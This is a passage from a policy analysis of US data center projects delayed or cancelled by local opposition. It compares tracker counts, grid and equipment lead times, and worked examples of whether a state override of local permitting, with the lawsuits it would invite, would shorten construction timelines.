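These add up to 47, so the report probably counts one project twice. Gutierrez does not treat the 46 projects as a representative sample. The research also drew on Data Center Watch, so the two counts are not independent. Neither count can include a site that a developer dropped before announcing it.

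Carbon Direct, since renamed Relae, counted 16 projects that local opposition stopped in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*).

| Count | Period | Projects | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | First quarter of 2026 | 75 | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | Blocked or delayed |
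| Heatmap | 2025 | 25 | Cancelled |
| Gutierrez | January 2024 to May 2026 | 46 | Cancelled, stalled or withdrawn; AI data centers only |
| Relae, in Johnson | Third quarter of 2026 | 16 | Stopped |

All of these numbers are small next to what developers have proposed. The projects cancelled in 2025 would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Developers disclosed plans for 36 gigawatts in the first quarter of 2026, according to Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* (2026). But many of those plans will fail even without local opposition. A CNN story by Goldman, *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built*, cites a count of 3,969 planned data centers, of which 802 were under construction. A Columbia University real estate professor told CNN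 that two-thirds of the planned capacity was "implausible".

### What else holds data centers up

In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the 140 data centers due to open that year would be late. It blamed power constraints, local opposition and shortages of grid equipment, according to Hiar's *Data center construction delays grow* (2026). At the time it was tracking only nine cancelled projects, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

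Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, dispute that half of the year's capacity is in trouble. They work with the research firm SemiAnalysis, which tracks construction through permit filings and satellite images. They argue that Sightline's estimate relies on announced projects, many of which never had a realistic chance of operating in 2026. Their own forecast of how much capacity the largest technology companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent over six months.

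SemiAnalysis also argues that local opposition often kills projects that exist only on paper but seldom stops one that has funding, equipment and a grid agreement. The firm sells forecasts to investors, so it has a reason to criticize rival estimates, but its argument fits the large gap between planned data centers and those under construction. The argument applies less to later years. A data center that opens in 2026 got its permits years earlier, so most refusals in 2026 would reduce capacity from about 2028 onward.

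For many projects the longest wait is for electricity. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that a grid connection takes 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric, which make much of the heavy electrical equipment, have sold their main product lines three to four years ahead. An engineering director at the developer Hut 8 told Construction Dive (2026) that the biggest bottleneck was electrical equipment with lead times that often ran from 40 to more than 60 weeks. Construction usually takes 18 to 24 months, according to Goldman's CNN story.

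The same story offers some evidence for an override. Goldman Sachs told CNN that getting construction permits approved was a bigger hurdle than bans. If the slow permits are local, a deadline for deciding on them would help. But large campuses also need state permits for air pollution and water, and limits on local zoning would not speed those up.

### The critical path

A project's "critical path" is the chain of steps that must follow one another and takes the longest to complete. It determines when the project finishes, so shortening any other step saves no time.

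Suppose a county takes 18 months to approve a data center campus, and construction takes another 18 months. A new law then cuts the approval time to five months, about the 150 days that the FCC gives cities to decide on a new cell tower. These figures are illustrative, though the construction time is at the low end of the range CNN reported.

The first campus depends on the grid and must wait four years for a connection. Its developer applies to the utility and the county on the same day. The building is ready after 36 months with the slow approval and after 23 months with the five-month limit. Either way, it stands idle until the connection is ready at 48 months, so the limit saves no time. Local approval would delay this campus only if it took more than 30 months.

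The second campus has its own gas power plant and does not need the grid. The developer has to get approval before it builds, so the two steps take 36 months in total. The five-month limit would cut that by 13 months, to 23.

That saving depends on when the power equipment arrives. If the developer orders generators on the first day and they take 30 months, the campus cannot open before month 30, and the limit saves only six months. If they take three years, the limit saves nothing. But Knuhtsen and colleagues report that manufacturers now commonly want a deposit of 10 to 15 percent to hold a place in the queue. A developer may not want to pay that before it has permission to build. If it orders only after approval, each month cut from the county's review lets the campus open a month sooner.

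| Campus | Opens with 18-month approval | Opens with five-month limit | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year wait for the grid | Month 48 | Month 48 | 0 |
| Own power, equipment ready in time | Month 36 | Month 23 | 13 |
| Own power, equipment takes 30 months, ordered on day one | Month 36 | Month 30 | 6 |
| Own power, equipment takes 30 months, ordered after approval | Month 48 | Month 35 | 13 |

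More developers are generating their own power because of long waits for the grid, so local approval will probably delay more projects than it does now. Gas plants can also provoke more opposition, as TechSpot notes.

However, a campus with its own power needs more than a county's permission. Project Jupiter, a campus planned for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, was supposed to run on gas turbines. The state's environment department received about 7,155 comments on the air permits and postponed its decision, and in April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells. Those still need gas, and the state land office had already refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In May, FERC opened a full review of the pipeline after its builder failed to get a sign-off from the state's historic preservation office. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and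 colleagues now expect the first power in 2029.

Local opponents slowed Project Jupiter at every step, and a count of data centers delayed by opposition could fairly include it. But state agencies and FERC made the decisions that held it up, so a deadline for the county would have saved no time.

### When the local government refuses

A deadline makes a council decide sooner but does not make it approve a project. In August 2025, several hundred residents attended a meeting in Monroe County, Georgia, about a proposed data center worth roughly $6 billion. The commissioners refused the rezoning 5–0. With a deadline, they might have refused it a few months earlier. A council that feels rushed may also be more likely to refuse.

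Gutierrez's list gives a rough idea of how many projects a deadline could help. The best candidates are the 14 that stalled, or about 30 percent, though a court order or a lost election held up some of those. A ban on moratoria might also have saved a few of the projects that developers withdrew. In most of the other withdrawals, the developer expected to lose the vote, so a faster vote would not have helped.

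Outright refusals seem to be becoming more common. Of the 30 projects on Gutierrez's list that were neither stalled nor revised, local governments refused or banned 10 and developers withdrew 20. In the third quarter of 2026, local governments formally refused seven projects and banned four, while developers withdrew five, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). One quarter is a small sample, but one would expect more refusals after a year in which opposing data centers became popular.

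These projects would need a stronger override, one that cancels the refusal, as West Virginia's law does, or lets a state agency decide again, as Michigan's does for solar farms. It would save a developer with another site the time it takes to move, but a developer with no other site could not build the campus without it.

### Moving to another site

Large companies can often move a project elsewhere. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that these companies buy land in several places and withdraw a proposal before a vote they expect to lose, so that opponents elsewhere can't cite a public refusal. They then submit a revised design or go to a friendlier county. Google withdrew its application for a campus in Franklin Township, Indiana, minutes before the decisive council vote in September 2025, which preserved its right to refile.

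How long a move delays a campus depends mostly on its place in line for electricity. Suppose that in month 18 the county refuses the campus with the four-year grid wait. If the developer has to start again at a site with the same wait, the campus opens in month 66, 18 months late. If the developer had requested a connection there in month six, the campus opens in month 54, six months late.

Such backup requests lengthen the queue for everyone. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of requests from large users, nearly five times the state's record demand. Developers file duplicates for several reasons, including to compare power prices and land, but if an override made approval more certain, they would need fewer backup sites and the queue might shorten. A calculation for a single campus would not include that benefit. Texas now discourages speculative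 requests without an override. It requires a study fee of at least $100,000 and proof that the developer controls the site, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report that such filings have slowed.

Moving is harder for a small developer that has spent its money on one piece of land. It will also get harder for everyone if fewer places will accept data centers. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments from Alaska to Florida restricting data centers before anyone has proposed one. These restrictions may never appear in counts of blocked projects. Some towns, such as Umatilla, Oregon, still want data centers, but they help a developer only if they also have power.

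Opposition had not reduced total construction by mid-2026. The main North American markets had a record 7,481 megawatts under construction, 25 percent more than a year earlier, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* (2026). Developers had chosen most of those sites before the backlash peaked, so the figure does not show how easily a developer could move to another site today.

### Lawsuits over an override

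Opponents can sue even when the local government supports a project. In December 2023 Prince William County, Virginia, approved the Digital Gateway, a 2,100-acre data center project near the Manassas battlefield. Residents sued, and in August 2025 a judge voided the approval because the county had not properly advertised the hearing. Bisnow reported that an appeals court agreed in the spring of 2026. S&P Global reported that the developer QTS abandoned the project that July, two and a half years after the county approved it.

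A project that used an override would be even more likely to face a lawsuit, because the county itself would have a reason to sue. The courts would first have to decide whether the new law was valid. The Ninth Circuit took almost two years to rule on the FCC's 2018 orders, but carriers could use most of the rules in the meantime. A data center developer would have more at stake, since a judge might halt construction and a lender might withhold billions of dollars while the permit was in doubt.

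Suppose a lawsuit stops work for two years on the campus with its own power plant. The override saved that campus 13 months, so it would open 11 months later than it would have with the slow local approval. If lawsuits held up half of all such projects for 26 months each, the average saving would be zero. A two-year lawsuit would not delay the opening of the campus that is waiting for the grid, because after a five-month approval it could wait up to 25 months to start construction and still open on time.

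The first projects to use an override would face most of this delay, and later ones would benefit once appeals courts had settled whether the law was valid. Disputes about individual sites would continue, though, and T-Mobile's case against Roswell shows how long they can last. Lawmakers could reduce the delay by giving opponents a short deadline to sue, sending cases straight to an appeals court, and letting construction continue unless a judge orders it to stop. These measures would not prevent lawsuits, and they would deepen the complaint that local people had lost their say.
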